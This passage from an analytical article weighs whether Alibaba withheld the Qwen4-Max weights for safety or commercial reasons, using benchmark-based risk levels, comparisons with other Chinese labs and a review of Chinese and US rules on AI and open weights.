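| Terminal-Bench | L1: 21.2, against Kimi's 68 on version 4.1 | L1: 48.5, against Kimi's 67.2 on version 4.0 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | L1: 16.1, against Kimi's 25 | L2: 26, against Kimi's 25 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | unclear: 61.8, no score for Kimi | possibly L3: 75.7, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The small model would most likely be at L1 in most or all risk areas, since much stronger open models are available. Under DeepSeek's rules, Alibaba could then have released it after an ordinary safety assessment.

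Qwen4-Max could be at any of the three levels, depending on the test. On FrontierCode, it is one point from L1, and its lead over Opus on DeepSWE is small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek will face the same difficulty with real risk tests, because a small measurement error near a boundary can change the conditions for a release.

Max is most likely to be above L1 in cyberattacks, because programming skill is useful for them. But its coding scores could be a poor guide to its attack ability, since Alibaba removed attack data from the training. To measure that ability, a tester would have to give Max and the strongest open models the same attack tasks, without filters. Public benchmarks also leave out most of what matters for chemical and biological risks.

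DeepSeek's levels set out when releasing a model's weights is acceptable. A high level for Max would not prove that Alibaba closed it for safety. Alibaba would not have to release the weights if the level were low, because a company can keep a harmless model closed to earn money from it.

### Safety steps by Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

In October, Moonshot said it had cut the hacking skills of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reported at the launch, and it released the weights within two weeks. This is the closest comparison with Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba also deliberately limited its flagship's attack skills that autumn but kept the weights closed. Moonshot evidently thought the limited model was safe enough to release.

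Zhipu and MiniMax also announced safety evaluations for GLM-5.4 and M4, but neither company has published levels like DeepSeek's, so outsiders can't tell which result would stop a release.

### Chinese and US rules

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The rules therefore apply to Alibaba for its Qwen app and to a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded Qwen4-35B-A3B, but generally not to a company that runs the model only for its own staff.

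Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register with the authorities. By April 2025, the registry had 3,739 AI tools from about 2,353 firms, according to a summary of a research paper on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The summary describes the definition of these services as vague and mentions a concern that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if the government doesn't manage them carefully.

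The rules may soon change. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover publishing weights, which is one stage of that cycle. The announcement leaves open whether they will and whether a law would treat a 35-billion-parameter model differently from one with 2.4 trillion.

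The US government has come closer to regulating the weights themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted weights that were already public. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The chip rule of November 2026 restricts Alibaba's access to computing power but not what it may publish.

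Some governments also restrict their own use of Chinese AI. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the DeepSeek app on government devices because of how it handles data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. NASA and the US Navy told their employees not to use DeepSeek. Running the weights on an agency's own isolated computers raises much less concern about data, but an employee can't assume that a broad instruction against using DeepSeek allows it.

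None of these rules explains why Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B but not Qwen4-Max. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is larger than Max, less than two weeks before Max launched, so Chinese law probably did not forbid companies to publish the weights of very large models.

### Safety or revenue

The best argument for the safety explanation is that it could account for the change between August and November, which the commercial explanation explains poorly. Alibaba's flagship gained about 19 points on DeepSWE in those three months. If its ability to attack computer systems rose as much, Alibaba may have considered Qwen3.8-Max safe to release but Qwen4-Max too dangerous, even after removing the attack data.

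But Alibaba also kept weaker Max models closed. Danger can hardly have been the main reason for keeping Qwen3.7-Max closed, because Alibaba released its stronger successor the same year. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as part of a shift from open to closed models. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus closed, and had begun to charge for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool. The article presents these changes as an effort to earn revenue from the best models, and notes that the Qwen team's leadership had changed.

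Alibaba talked about safety at the launch of Max but didn't connect it with the closed weights, which is also weak evidence that safety was not the main reason for closing them. A company that holds back a product for safety can expect some credit for it, so it has more reason to explain the decision than a company that wants more revenue. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of its own models to meet safety standards, as 刘 reports, and DeepSeek explained its new restrictions in detail.

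The commercial explanation is therefore more likely, although Alibaba may have had both reasons. The following evidence would help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Would favour safety | Would favour revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Max without filters | It is clearly more dangerous than any open model | It is no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Private licences for the weights | Alibaba refuses them or demands strict security | Alibaba sells them to any host that pays enough |
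| Timing of a later release | It follows new safeguards or a stronger open model from another lab | It follows a new flagship or a fall in API sales |
| Records of the decision | A safety review rejected the release | Managers approved the closed launch before the safety tests |

The records would be the most direct evidence, but Alibaba is unlikely to publish them. Outsiders are more likely to learn something from private licences. If Alibaba let ordinary cloud companies run Max on their own servers for a fee, it would be hard to argue that the weights were too dangerous to leave Alibaba's control.
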